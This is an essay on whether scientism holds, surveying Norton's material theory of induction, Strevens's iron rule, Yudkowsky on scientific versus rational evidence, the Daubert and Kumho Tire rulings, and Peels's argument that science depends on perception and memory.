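Generalizing from some samples of an element to all of them has the same form as generalizing from some samples of wax to all wax, but chemists rely on the first inference and would be foolish to rely on the second. Norton explains the difference by facts about the materials. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton thinks we can't repair the rule for generalizing from samples by limiting it to uniform kinds of stuff, because we can't say what "uniform" means here without either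 mentioning particular facts about elements or just repeating that the rule works for them.

He concludes that facts about each subject justify the inductive inferences people make in it, which are inferences that go beyond what the evidence strictly implies. He holds that no universal rule justifies them, and his slogan is "All induction is local". He calls this the material theory of induction, in contrast with formal theories, in which an inference is good because it fits a general template. A general principle such as "nature is uniform" does not help, because nature is uniform in only some respects, and the sciences have to find out which.

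On this view, Bayes' theorem is another template. It yields a result only once someone supplies the likelihoods, which depend on facts about the subject. For example, we can't tell whether seeing a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white until we decide how likely we were to see one if the claim is false. Norton says that the likelihoods in each subject make up their own "mini-inductive logic".

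A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this. The plumber's numbers came from her knowledge of pipes, and a chemist's knowledge of elements can go into the priors and likelihoods for bismuth. But Norton also argues that in some cases the rules of probability do not apply. According to the steady state theory, a former rival to the big bang theory, hydrogen atoms appear at random and uniformly throughout infinite space. The probability that a particular atom appears in a given cubic mile must then be the same for every cubic mile. If it is greater than zero, however small, the probabilities for all the cubic miles add up to infinity instead of 1, and if it is zero, the usual rules make them add up to zero. Mathematicians can avoid this by relaxing one of the rules, but then the ordinary rules do not hold in every case.

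Norton also discusses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's answer to why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if we spread our probability roughly evenly over the worlds, the probability that there would be nothing is zero. Norton thinks it is absurd to draw such a strong conclusion from practically no information, and he blames the use of probabilities where no facts justify them. Bayesians could blame the even spread instead, but they would then need to say which other prior is correct.

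Norton still endorses Bayesian methods where the facts support them. He calls them "a wonderful instrument" in those cases, particularly for combining conflicting evidence. For example, fossils once suggested that the Earth was old, while calculations from its cooling suggested that it was young. Asking which theory gives the best explanation offers little guidance in such a case, but Bayesians with well-founded probabilities can calculate the answer.

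In *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2010), the philosopher of science John Worrall argues that Norton's local inferences, if they are any good, already involve general principles. The inference about bismuth relies on the claim that samples of an element are generally alike, which covers far more samples than anybody has tested. Chemists must have reached that claim by another induction, which relied on further facts, and so on. Norton can reply that people always begin with some facts and can check any of them when they have a reason to. That is how inquiry normally goes, but it does not show why someone who doubted all the inductions at once should trust any of them. Bayesians, who need priors to start from, have no better answer.

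### What is left of a single method

If Norton is right, no universal rule makes an inference from evidence a good one, so scientism cannot rest on one. In his later book *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he denies that the facts that license inferences in different subjects can be combined into one universal system. People in every subject can still ask which facts make an inference safe, check those facts, and learn more of them when the inference looks risky. This general advice is as good for a plumber as for a scientist, but it is very thin, because all the detailed guidance comes from knowledge of the subject.

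The advantage of science would then come mainly from what scientists have found out. Before Antoine Lavoisier and his successors established modern chemistry in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, it was hard to tell which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Once chemists knew which substances were elements or compounds, they could safely generalise from a few samples, though Norton thinks their rules of inference had hardly changed. On this account, a chemist can infer more about bismuth than a plumber can because the chemist knows more about elements, and knowledge of old pipes gives the plumber the same kind of advantage with a damp floor.

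Norton's theory and the Bayesian one lead to much the same verdict on fortune-telling. Norton says we should expect little from someone who predicts the future by reading animal entrails, however expertly, because the world does not work in a way that allows it. He makes an exception for predictions about the health of the animal's flock. We know from facts about sheep and wars that entrails are good evidence about a flock's health but bad evidence about how a war will go.

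## Does science leave out evidence that a rational person would use?

Bayesians and Norton agree that people should use any evidence that bears on a question, whether or not it comes from a laboratory. Scientists leave some of this evidence out of their papers. A physicist may believe a theory partly because its equations are elegant, and a chemist may doubt a result because she knows the technician is careless, but neither would normally offer these reasons to a journal. If science includes only what scientists may argue in public, then scientific method is narrower than rational inference, and people can have good reasons for beliefs that no scientist could publish.

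### The iron rule

Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, thinks this restriction makes modern science work. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he states a rule with two parts. First, scientists must try to settle all their arguments by empirical testing. Second, to decide between two hypotheses, they must look for an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain and the other cannot, given the background assumptions that go with each.

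Around 1830, some physicists thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, and others thought it was the motion of small particles. Strevens imagines two professors arguing about how the sun's heat crosses empty space, where there are no particles to move. The one who believes in motion suggests that the heat turns into rays. If so, a pane of glass in a vacuum chamber should hardly slow the heat, but the glass should hold back a fluid. A professor whose theory fails the test can blame an assumption, perhaps that the fluid cannot slip through tiny holes in the glass, and the two can then agree on another test. They can disagree about what the results show as long as they agree on how to continue the argument.

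The rule covers official argument, in journals and conference talks, but not private thought. In *The Drive for Objectivity*, Strevens illustrates this with Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919. One telescope in Brazil gave a deflection of 0.86 seconds of arc, which agreed with Newton's prediction rather than Einstein's. Eddington disregarded its photographs because they were out of focus. He had good reason to do so only if the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror in a way that changed the scale of the pictures, rather than just blurring them. The published paper admits it is hard to say which happened.

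Strevens thinks Eddington leaned towards Einstein because he found the theory elegant and hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. Eddington couldn't print either reason, so he printed the measurements and left a gap in the argument. Strevens calls this removal of personal judgement "sterilization". He thinks it is useful because later readers can combine the same measurements with their own estimates of what went wrong with the mirror.

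### Whewell's geology

Strevens's best example of how strange the rule is concerns William Whewell, who wrote on both theology and the history of science. By the 1830s geologists knew from fossils that very different animals had populated the earth in different periods. Whewell believed God had created new species each time, which was a reasonable and conventional opinion twenty years before Darwin published his theory. He also believed people could learn about God's plans, and in 1833 he wrote a book about the signs of those plans in nature. He therefore seemed the ideal person to combine theology and geology in a single history of life.

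In his 1837 history of the sciences, Whewell insisted that theology "must never be allowed to influence our physics or our geology". In *The Supremacy of Observation*, Strevens compares this to two children looking for a lost dog, one by asking neighbours and the other by searching the parks. If a neighbour has seen the dog on the east side of town, the child searching the parks should obviously hear about it. Whewell thought theology gave him information of this kind about the history of life, but he kept it out of geology. According to Strevens, he was obeying a rule that scientists already took for granted.

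Strevens thinks the rule was worth obeying because rival theories often differ only in small details that are dull and laborious to measure. The biochemist Andrew Schally estimated that he processed the brain tissue of 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. Few people would do such work if they could win the argument with clever philosophy. The rule makes testing the only way to win, so even vain and quarrelsome people produce data. In geology, people who disagreed about God could also add to the same fossil record, which Darwin later used to argue against Whewell's view.

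This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how science would have developed from the seventeenth century without the rule. Printing, better lenses and new mathematics arrived at about the same time. Strevens, in *Science's Strategic Irrationality*, replies that none of these is essential to science in general, since chemists, for example, made progress without advanced mathematics. Even so, the benefit might come from having some strict, shared procedure rather than this particular rule. Mathematicians, for example, accept only proofs and have also made steady progress.

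### Beauty as evidence

Most readers today will doubt that theology was evidence about fossils, so they will think geologists lost nothing by ignoring it. Strevens therefore needs a case in which scientists excluded good reasons, and he offers one in *The War Against Beauty*.

In the early 1960s the physicist Murray Gell-Mann arranged the known particles into symmetrical groups that he found beautiful. In 1962 he noticed that nine particles fit into a group of ten, and he predicted the tenth. Experimenters found it two years later. Gell-Mann said in a talk that beauty was "a chief criterion for the selection of the correct hypothesis", but he did not argue from beauty in his official papers on the scheme.

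Beauty has also misled people. In 1821 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay proposed that every group of animals divides into five subgroups, each of which divides into five more. British naturalists took up the scheme enthusiastically, and the young Darwin filled more than 80 pages of notes trying to reconcile it with evolution. By the end of the 1830s, naturalists had found that the scheme's supporters were raising and lowering the ranks of groups to make them fit the pattern of fives.

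Strevens recommends keeping track of where symmetry is a good guide. It may turn out to work in particle physics but not in classifying beetles, and a reasonable inquirer would use it where it works. Scientists who obey the iron rule ignore it everywhere. He compares them to someone who receives an envelope that probably contains valuable information and throws it away unopened. He calls ignoring symmetry irrational, though he also thinks that doing so has served science brilliantly. According to the review in Physics World, he advises against meddling with the rule even to help string theory, whose supporters have few experiments to cite.

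The loss in Gell-Mann's case was small, because physicists had to wait only two years for the experiment. The rule is also probably less strict than Strevens believes. Particle physicists have published many papers guided by "naturalness", the idea that a good theory should not depend on finely tuned numbers. Strevens can reply that these physicists were choosing which theories to test, not claiming to have shown that any of them was true. But if someone records successes and failures, as he recommends, that record is itself an observation. A physicist who trusts symmetry because it has often led to correct predictions is reasoning from experience, much like a plumber who trusts her moisture meter.

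### Rational, legal and scientific evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, also thinks that scientists use a restricted kind of evidence. In *Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace define rational evidence in the Bayesian sense, as any observation whose likelihood depends on whether the hypothesis is true. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that courts and scientists each accept only part of this evidence, for practical reasons.

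Suppose your friend the police commissioner tells you in confidence who runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult the man, so the tip must be strong evidence. But a court should not imprison him because of it. If courts locked up everyone a commissioner named, they might catch a lot of criminals at first, but in time criminals would hide better and corrupt commissioners would name their enemies. The tip is good evidence partly because courts do not accept it. Elegance in physics may likewise be good evidence partly because editors do not accept it as proof. If they did, authors would probably start to judge their own theories elegant.

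Yudkowsky defines science as the publicly reproducible knowledge of humankind, which consists of generalisations that anyone can test again. He gives the example of a sentence he wrote at 8:33 in the evening on 18 August 2007, saying that he was wearing white socks. His readers could reasonably believe him, and he could have testified to it in court, but he says the statement was not scientific because no reader could run an experiment to check it. Our knowledge that Alexander the Great existed is not scientific by this definition either, because it depends on authorities such as Plutarch.

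One reader asked whether a paper about a single supernova would then not count as science. Yudkowsky answered that the data are scientific *evidence*, because astronomers can use them to form generalisations about supernovae, but that the sighting itself is a historical fact. This answer is consistent, but it would exclude a lot of geology. The dinosaurs died out only once, and few geologists would accept that their account of the extinction is merely evidence for a generalisation. Geologists cannot repeat the extinction, but they can all examine the rocks, just as historians can all examine the coins that Alexander issued. If science only requires that others can inspect the evidence, which is close to epistemic evaluability, then claims about Alexander may count as scientific, although the claim about the socks still would not.

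Yudkowsky would not regard this as a refutation, because he treats the definition as a choice about what is useful. He would even like to reserve the word "science" for knowledge in journals that anyone can read for free. But he does not think we can choose what counts as rational evidence. A result in a journal that costs $20,000 a year would still be evidence for anyone who saw it, whatever we called it.

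### Expert witnesses

Courts have had to decide how scientific an expert's evidence must be, and their rules vary a good deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, no approach to evidence and proof is common to all legal systems. A tip makes a man's guilt equally probable in two countries, even if only one country's courts will hear it.

In the US case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two boys born with deformed limbs blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The lower courts rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not a strict requirement. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets experts testify from "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge", and the Court concentrated on "scientific".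 In a passage that Hohenberg quotes, it said that a claim "must be derived by the scientific method" to count as scientific knowledge. It suggested that judges ask whether the claim can be tested and has been, whether it has gone through peer review, how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it. It cited Popper on the first question.

*Daubert* left open what judges should do about experts who are not scientists. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court heard a case about a tyre that had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert had examined the tyre by sight and touch. He used his own rule, which was to conclude that a tyre was defective if he found fewer than two of four physical signs that it had been run with too little air or too much weight. The trial judge excluded his testimony as unreliable. An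 appeals court reversed that decision because it thought that *Daubert* applied only to science and that the expert was relying on experience.

The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge and extended the duty to check reliability to all expert testimony. It gave three reasons for refusing to separate scientific from technical knowledge. First, Rule 702 mentions both kinds without distinguishing them. Second, the law lets every expert offer opinions that ordinary witnesses may not, on the assumption that the expert's discipline provides a reliable basis for them, and this assumption needs checking for an engineer as much as for a chemist. Third, the Court thought judges would find the distinction difficult or even impossible to apply, because engineers rely on science, scientists rely on well-engineered machines, and there is "no clear line" between the two kinds of knowledge.

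The justices allowed judges to adapt the Daubert questions to the case, and did not say that all experts should work like physicists. In their example, a judge might ask whether a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff had prepared in a way that others in the trade would accept. They also warned that general acceptance within a field does not show reliability if the field itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

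This is close to Laudan's advice to philosophers. The decision doesn't settle the philosophical question, since the Court was interpreting a legal rule and wanted judges to be able to apply it. But it shows that an institution can screen evidence for reliability without first defining science. It also counts against inferring from Daubert that only scientists have expert knowledge, because under Kumho Tire a good engineer may testify without qualifying as a scientist.

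### Science against Bayes

In 2008 Yudkowsky went further and argued that the rules of science can conflict with Bayesian reasoning. His example in *The Dilemma* comes from quantum mechanics. The equations describe a particle as being in a mixture of several states, yet anyone who measures it finds only one. According to the collapse view, the other states vanish when someone measures the particle. According to the many-worlds view, every result occurs in its own branch of the universe. Both views fit all the experiments so far.

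Yudkowsky describes the traditional rules of science as requiring a new theory to beat the old one by making a successful new prediction. Many-worlds has not done this, so physicists who decline to adopt it are following the rules. A Bayesian also considers how simple each theory is. Yudkowsky measures simplicity by the length of the computer program needed to state a theory, and thinks the collapse view needs a longer program because it adds a rule for measurements.

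In the method he has in mind, called Solomonoff induction, the prior probability of a theory halves with each binary digit added to its program. Suppose, for illustration, that the collapse rule adds 20 digits. The prior odds in favour of many-worlds are then 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. No experiment so far favours either theory, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

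Yudkowsky understands why scientists have a rule against this kind of reasoning. For centuries, people who trusted their own sense of what was reasonable made serious mistakes, and if elegance were enough to justify a theory, somebody would soon add angels to physics. He doesn't think teaching scientists about Solomonoff induction would solve the problem. In *Science Doesn’t Trust Your Rationality*, he suggests that the social rules of science exist because people are too good at deceiving themselves.

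He also thinks that the rules allow too much. As a teenager he believed that consciousness came from loops in time hidden in quantum gravity. He recalls in *When Science Can't Help* that he was careful to choose a theory with new predictions, for example about tiny structures inside neurons. He could have spent ten years testing it without anyone accusing him of breaking the rules of science. By following those rules he could have found out that he was wrong, but not that the idea was too improbable to be worth ten years.

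Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, objects that philosophers usually treat Bayesianism as a successful model of scientific practice, so it makes little sense to set the two against each other. He adds that a Bayesian cannot settle the dispute about quantum mechanics, because the data favour neither side, and that beauty and simplicity have often favoured the wrong theory. The point about the data does not really answer Yudkowsky, who agrees that they are neutral, because a Bayesian would then keep her prior odds, which may be far from even. Pigliucci's doubts about simplicity are more serious, since Yudkowsky's whole argument depends on it.

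Several readers of Yudkowsky's post made better objections. One pointed out that simplicity has long been part of science, since Copernicus's system at first fitted the data no better than Ptolemy's and attracted people because it was simpler. If so, Yudkowsky is contrasting Bayes with a caricature of science. Another noted that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that switching languages could easily offset 20 digits. A third complained that supporters of many-worlds have not shown how to derive the observed probabilities from it. If they need an extra rule, their program gets longer too.

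Yudkowsky is probably right that a person can have reasons to prefer one of two theories that no experiment has distinguished. A theory that added an undetectable angel to each electron would also fit the data, but nobody should consider it equally likely. However, many-worlds is a poor example for persuading people to trust such reasons, because even those who accept probability theory and value simplicity disagree about whether it is simpler than its rivals. Demanding a new prediction is most useful in such disputes.

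### A rule for publishing or for thinking

If a belief is scientific only when its grounds could pass a public filter, such as the iron rule or Yudkowsky's test of reproducibility, then some reasonable beliefs are not scientific. This is a problem for strong scientism only if some of those beliefs are also knowledge. The commissioner's tip may not provide knowledge, since it could justify avoiding a man without being enough to know that he is a criminal. But Yudkowsky did know the colour of the socks, because he looked at them, and the keys in the coat pocket are a similar case. So if science requires a public filter, strong scientism is false unless its defenders adopt Mizrahi's narrower sense of "knowledge".

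A defender can reply that the filter belongs to the institution of science and not to its method. Strevens says that the iron rule governs what scientists publish and leaves their private reasoning free. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in Daubert, saying that some sound claims are too new, too particular or of too little interest to publish. On this view, someone who believes the commissioner because his earlier tips were accurate is reasoning scientifically, even if no journal would print the result. In *Temporal naturalism*, the physicist Lee Smolin (2013) gives even the institution a looser rule than Strevens does. He thinks scientists must accept whatever "rational argument from public evidence" can settle, and encourage a variety of views when it cannot settle a question. Under that rule, scientists would be welcome to publish an argument from simplicity.

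The problem with this reply is that much of the case for scientism rests on the success of science, and the filter may explain much of that success. Newton, for example, wrote over a million words on alchemy, published none of them, and also used biblical prophecy to calculate a date for the Second Coming. He was as clever in these studies as in his physics, and he did many alchemical experiments. But in his published physics he judged theories by how well they explained what people could observe, and that work lasted. A defender who identifies science with good private reasoning has to explain why Newton did so much better in physics than in alchemy or prophecy. Part of the answer is surely that there were no good theories of alchemy or prophecy to find, but nobody was checking his work on those subjects either.

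Supporters of weak scientism can welcome the filter, because it helps explain why published science is more reliable than most other sources. But they cannot infer that a person should rely on published science alone. Suppose a doctor knows from trials that an antibiotic usually works, but her patient mentions that it gave him a dangerous rash ten years ago. No one can safely reproduce that observation, and no journal would publish it as a finding about the drug, but she should still take it into account and probably prescribe something else.

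## Does science depend on knowledge that is not scientific?

The patient with the rash saw and felt it at the time, and remembered it ten years later. He did no research. According to strong scientism, either he was doing science or he didn't know he'd had a rash. Many opponents think ordinary cases like his refute the view. Some add that science would be impossible without such knowledge, because every scientist relies on seeing, remembering and thinking.

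### Rain, breakfast and headaches

A woman looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. She remembers that she had porridge for breakfast, and she knows that her head aches. She learned none of this from a test or a study. In *Presuppositions of (human movement) science*, the philosopher René van Woudenberg (2017) lists perception, memory and awareness of one's own mind as separate sources of knowledge, along with reasoning, testimony and proprioception, the sense by which people know where their arms and legs are without looking.

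A scientist could have found out about the rain and the porridge by other means, perhaps with a rain gauge and a camera in the kitchen. This doesn't help strong scientism much, since the woman knew without them. The headache is a harder case, because neuroscientists could only have learned which brain activity goes with headaches by asking people whether their heads hurt. If a scan of her brain showed no sign of a headache but she sincerely said she had one, we should doubt the scan first. People do make mistakes about their own minds, for instance about why they took a job, but it is hard to see how she could be wrong about whether her head hurts.

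Thomas Nagel's argument about subjective experience concerns what it is like to have such a pain. In his 1974 example, a zoologist could know exactly how bats find moths by echo and still not know what this is like for the bat. Nagel thinks physical science leaves such facts out because it describes the world in terms that do not depend on any creature's point of view. He leaves room for an expanded science, so his argument counts only against the physical sciences as they are now. An expanded science might explain how the woman knows about her headache, but she already knows about it without that explanation.

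A defender can set aside all three cases, along with the example of the keys in the coat pocket, by adopting Mizrahi's narrower sense of "knowledge". But strong scientism is then only a claim about universities, and it doesn't deny that people can know without science that they have a headache.

### Peels's fundamental argument

A tougher defender could deny that looking and remembering give knowledge at all, since people often misperceive and misremember. Rik Peels argues in *The Fundamental Argument against Scientism* (2017) that anyone who says this has to give up science too. Hietanen and colleagues lay out his argument in detail, and it comes to this:

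1. Suppose that only natural science gives knowledge.
2. Then sources of belief outside science, such as perception, memory and introspection, do not give knowledge.
3. Natural science does give knowledge.
4. Scientists inevitably rely on those outside sources.
5. If they do, their results are knowledge only if the outside sources give knowledge.
6. From 3, 4 and 5, the outside sources do give knowledge. This contradicts 2, so the supposition is false.

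A chemist who measures the boiling point of a liquid has to read her thermometer, remember which liquid she put in the flask, and work out an average. If nobody ever learned anything by looking at a thermometer, it is hard to see how she could know the boiling point.

No supporter of scientism will want to give up step 3. Hietanen and colleagues dispute step 4 because they see no reason to count the senses as unscientific. In their view, a source is non-scientific only if nobody can assess its reliability, or if people have assessed it and found it worthless. Perception meets neither condition, so it is not a non-scientific source. This reply saves strong scientism by widening "science" to include even looking out of a window, so the reply's value depends on what the wider definition still excludes.

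Their other reply, which concerns step 5, does not require a new definition.

### Clean water from sewage

Jeroen de Ridder, another critic of scientism, argued in 2016 that "garbage in, garbage out" applies to knowledge as it does to computing. If you start with beliefs of very poor quality, you can't improve them just by performing further operations on them. Hietanen and colleagues answer that a water treatment plant turns sewage into drinking water, and that scientists do something similar. They look for sources of error, correct them, check whether their theories now describe and predict things better, and repeat the process. They have no guarantee that this will work, but they can try it and see.

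A calculation supports this reply. Suppose five bystanders glimpse a car that is equally likely to be red or blue, and each has a one in five chance of getting the colour wrong. Most of us would say that no single bystander knows the colour. But if all five independently say "red", each report multiplies the odds that the car was red by four, which brings them to 1,024 to one. A detective who heard all five could reasonably claim to know the colour, although none of her witnesses did. Step 5 is doubtful as a general rule, because people can sometimes get knowledge by combining things that fall short of it.

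Hietanen and colleagues conclude that common sense must have some value if science is to start from it. They accept that a water treatment plant cannot produce drinking water from a substance that contains no water. Similarly, reports from five bystanders who guessed at random would not change the odds. Hietanen and colleagues think common sense obviously has some value, since people have relied on it for so long.

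Joseph Milburn replied to them in *The Fundamental Argument without any garbage* (2024). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he takes the crucial premise to be that the sciences could not give us knowledge if non-scientific sources did not. Even the detective, whose case seems to count against this, had to hear what the five witnesses said. A defender of strong scientism could consistently treat her hearing, and every other observation anyone makes, as one more imperfect input. But he would then be saying that the chemist knows the boiling point of her liquid without ever knowing what her thermometer reads, which is much harder to believe than that people know things by looking.

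### Checking the senses with the senses

Van Woudenberg rejects another possible defence, that perception does give knowledge but only because scientists have shown when we can trust it. He argues that nobody could show this without circular reasoning. Suppose I try to prove that my perception is reliable from its record. I perceived an ape and there was one, I perceived a bear and there was one, and after enough animals I conclude that perception is reliable. But I know that there was an ape only because I looked, or because I asked somebody else who had looked.

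I can't accept the premises of this argument unless I already trust perception. Philosophers call such an argument *epistemically circular*. It is less crude than a circular argument that includes its conclusion among its premises. Any argument that reasoning is reliable is epistemically circular too, because making it requires reasoning.

Van Woudenberg contrasts our faculties with scientific instruments, which we can check by other means. His example is the Wingate test, which sports scientists use to measure muscular power. He gives its "test-retest" reliability as 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This is a poor example, because that figure measures how consistent the test's results are when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale is a better example because we can check it with known weights, though we still rely on perception to read the dial.

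A circular check, such as using perception to test perception, is still useful because it can fail. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, but it feels straight. If our senses were very unreliable, they would probably disagree like this all the time, and we would often bump into things. We can therefore use perception to find errors in perception, and scientists have found many. But we can't use it to rule out an error that affects all our senses in the same way all the time.

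Scientists have improved on ordinary perception, but they had to rely on it to do so, which means their work can't be the reason perception gives knowledge in the first place. People knew when it was raining long before anybody studied the eye. This doesn't make perception more secure than science. Anyone who distrusts perception because studying it requires using it must also distrust science, along with nearly everything else.

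### An orderly world

Critics also argue that science has presuppositions, especially that the world exists outside our minds and follows regular laws. In one sense van Woudenberg distinguishes, an activity presupposes a statement if nobody can sensibly take part in the activity while denying the statement. Tennis, for example, presupposes that rackets can hit balls. When physiologists find that unaccustomed exercise damages some people's muscle fibres and conclude that it does so in general, they presuppose that muscles behave alike in similar conditions.

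David Hume pointed out in 1748 that we can't prove this kind of regularity from experience. He wrote that all arguments from experience are "founded on the supposition of that resemblance" between past and future. Quillette (2018) uses a related example against scientism, in which a student in a psychological study presses one of two inputs on a computer and it prints a number. If one input has printed an even number a hundred times, she will expect another, but the programmer may have arranged for something else to happen on the next press. Similarly, a physicist expects gravity to work tomorrow but can't prove from past experience that it will.

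Hietanen and colleagues reply that a scientist doesn't have to believe in regularities before she starts. She can adopt the hypothesis that there are some and look for them. If there are none, she will have wasted her time. Boudry agrees, and calls the supposed presuppositions working hypotheses. A reader of Pigliucci's article on the Blog of the APA gave the example of physicists, who are looking for a quantum theory of gravity although they have no guarantee that one exists.

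This reply is compatible with van Woudenberg's definition. A prospector would be silly to dig while denying that there was any gold, but he doesn't have to believe that there is some. Hope is less adequate once the scientist draws conclusions. An astronomer who says she *knows* the date of the next eclipse is relying on the planets to keep moving as they have, and her claim wouldn't be justified if she only hoped they would. She could appeal to past success, as Coyne does in *A misguided attack on scientism in Quillette* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) when he says that "we justify science by works rather than faith". That is probably the best reason anyone can give, but Hume was asking why we should rely on past successes.

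Pigliucci argues on the Blog of the APA that the existence of a physical world and the constancy of the laws of physics are axioms, not hypotheses. He asks what experiments scientists do to test either one, and thinks they take both for granted because they have to start somewhere.

He is wrong about the laws, at least in part. Physicists compare light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago with light from the same elements in the laboratory, to see whether certain constants of nature have changed. They have to assume other regularities to interpret the results, but they can test any particular one. He is right about the physical world. An evil demon could give us exactly the experiences that a physical world would give us. The demon hypothesis and the physical-world hypothesis predict every observation equally well, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no experiment can favour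 either. So Boudry is wrong to claim that scientists test the existence of the external world as they go along.

A better answer, from Hietanen and colleagues, is that successful science doesn't depend on whether the external world is "real". They write that "You can do science in a vat too", meaning that a brain kept alive in a laboratory and fed artificial experiences could still look for patterns in them. But on this view science gives us knowledge only of patterns in experience, whereas most geologists think they have learned something about the rocks themselves.

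Even if Pigliucci is right that scientists assume a physical world exists, this refutes strong scientism only if somebody *knows* by non-scientific means that it exists. Van Woudenberg says we cannot establish, scientifically or in any other way, that human beings are capable of knowledge. If he is right, he has found an assumption that everyone makes, not a rival source of knowledge. He could reply that people know plenty of things they can't prove to a determined sceptic. That seems true, but the astronomer can then say the same about the regularity of nature, and it isn't obvious that she knows about it from anything except long experience.

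Van Woudenberg also thinks researchers need standards of value that science can't supply. For example, he thinks understanding how the body absorbs water, carbohydrate and sodium matters much more than the interesting fact that coconut water rehydrates people well, because rehydration solutions based on that understanding have saved thousands of lives. This is a sensible point about choosing research, but he also says that a standard of value can't be true or false. If so, it isn't knowledge either, and strong scientism doesn't rule it out.

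### Buildings and crosswords

Boudry thinks everyone who argues this way commits what he calls the "foundationalist fallacy". Foundationalists believe that some of our beliefs need no support from other beliefs and that the rest depend on them. Boudry objects that we can always ask what these basic beliefs rest on. He compares this to the old story in which the earth stands on elephants, the elephants on a turtle, and the turtle on a larger turtle.

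The main alternative is coherentism, the view that beliefs support one another. Boudry compares knowledge to a web, and borrows Susan Haack's comparison of science to a crossword puzzle. Suppose the clue for a four-letter word is "big cat". The answer could be LION or PUMA. The clue for the word running down from its second square is "frozen water", which suggests ICE, so the first answer is probably LION. Each answer makes the other more likely. You can start anywhere and correct mistakes later, and no answer is the foundation for all the others.

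Pigliucci replies that philosophers are far from settling the debate between foundationalists and coherentists, and that even a web has to hang from something. He also thinks it is useful to look at the first few turtles, even if there are always more. His point about the web is the strongest, because beliefs can fit together and still be false. Someone who ignored the clues could fill a whole crossword with words that cross correctly and get every one of them wrong.

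The crossword is a better comparison than the web because a crossword has clues that the solver doesn't make up, and in science observation supplies many of the clues. The comparison counts against the view that science needs an infallible starting point, but it doesn't answer Peels. In his fourth step he claims only that scientists rely on perception and memory, which they do whether they build on a foundation or check their beliefs against one another and against observation.

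### Which scientism the argument defeats

The woman at the window is a counterexample to Rosenberg's view that only the natural sciences give knowledge. Adding history and sociology to the sciences doesn't help, because she didn't consult those either. Coyne might say that looking at the rain is a small observation and so belongs to science broadly construed, but his broad definition requires a test, and she knew that her head hurt without testing anything. Peels's argument makes it hard to deny that she knows such things, though the everyday cases are more convincing than his fifth step.

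The argument does not show that every supposed source of knowledge outside science is a good one. Van Woudenberg mentions philosophers who believe in a moral sense or a sense of God, but he says that scientists don't draw on moral or religious sources in their work. Supporters of revelation therefore can't argue that it must give knowledge because science would collapse without it, and they need some other argument.

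Weak scientism is easier to defend, since the best source of knowledge can depend on poorer ones, just as clean water can come from a dirty river. The exception is the version that holds science to be the best form of inquiry for every kind of knowledge, because research is unlikely to tell the woman whether her head aches better than she already can. Mizrahi's version requires only that most scientific claims do better than most others, so it can accept that she knows this better than science does.

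## Can scientism be justified by its own standard?

Everyday perception and memory are counterexamples to strong scientism. Many critics think the view also fails by its own standard. If only science gives knowledge, then we can know that scientism is true only through science, and no scientist seems to have discovered it. Jeroen de Ridder made this *self-reference objection* in 2014, in a passage that Mizrahi quotes. He wrote that since scientism is not a scientific claim, "it would seem scientism cannot be known by anyone", and asked why anybody should then believe or assert it.

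Hietanen and colleagues set the objection out in steps:

1. It is rational to accept scientism only if scientific research, and nothing else, justifies it.
2. Scientific research alone does not and cannot justify scientism.
3. So it is not rational to accept scientism.

The first premise applies strong scientism's rule for all beliefs to scientism itself. Rik Peels defends the second premise by arguing that nobody could establish scientism by an experiment or a statistical study, or deduce it from elementary truths of logic or mathematics.

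Peels draws the stronger conclusion that scientism is false. To reach it, he assumes that if scientism is true, we can rationally believe it. Hietanen and colleagues call the differences between the two versions mainly superficial, but Peels's version depends on this assumption, which is doubtful. The number of birds flying over Rome when Caesar died was either odd or even, and nobody will ever have a reason to believe one rather than the other. Scientism could likewise be true even if nobody could justify believing it, though its supporters would then have no grounds for asserting it.

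### The verification principle

The logical empiricists had already faced a similar problem. Many of them held that a statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity follows from logic and the meanings of its words, or if some observation could count for or against it. They used this *verification principle* to dismiss much of metaphysics as nonsense. But the principle doesn't seem to be true by definition, and it is hard to think of an observation that would test it, so by its own standard it looks meaningless. Mizrahi, who cites a 1951 paper by Carl Hempel for this problem, thinks it inspired the objection to scientism.

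The verification principle was in a worse position than scientism. If it failed its own standard it was meaningless, and so couldn't be true, whereas scientism would only be unjustified and could still be true. The principle's defenders could answer that they were only proposing a way to use the word "meaningful", and that a proposal can be useful without being true. Ladyman later defended scientism in a similar way.

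### No evidence, or no possible evidence

The second premise combines the claim that no scientist has yet confirmed scientism with the claim that no scientist could. Only the second claim would make strong scientism incoherent. If the evidence is merely missing, according to Hietanen and colleagues, a supporter shouldn't be fully committed to scientism but can still adopt it as a working hypothesis.

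They think evidence is possible because people can compare methods. Suppose we want to know whether meteorologists predict rain better than farmers who go by old sayings. We can record both sets of forecasts for a year and count the successes. Many such comparisons would support or undermine the claim that science is the most reliable source. Peels points out that a supporter needs evidence against the alternatives as well as evidence that science works. Hietanen and colleagues add that the standard of comparison must not be arbitrary, so different people who apply it should generally reach the same verdict. One standard they suggest is how often a method gives knowledge that lets people intervene successfully in the world.

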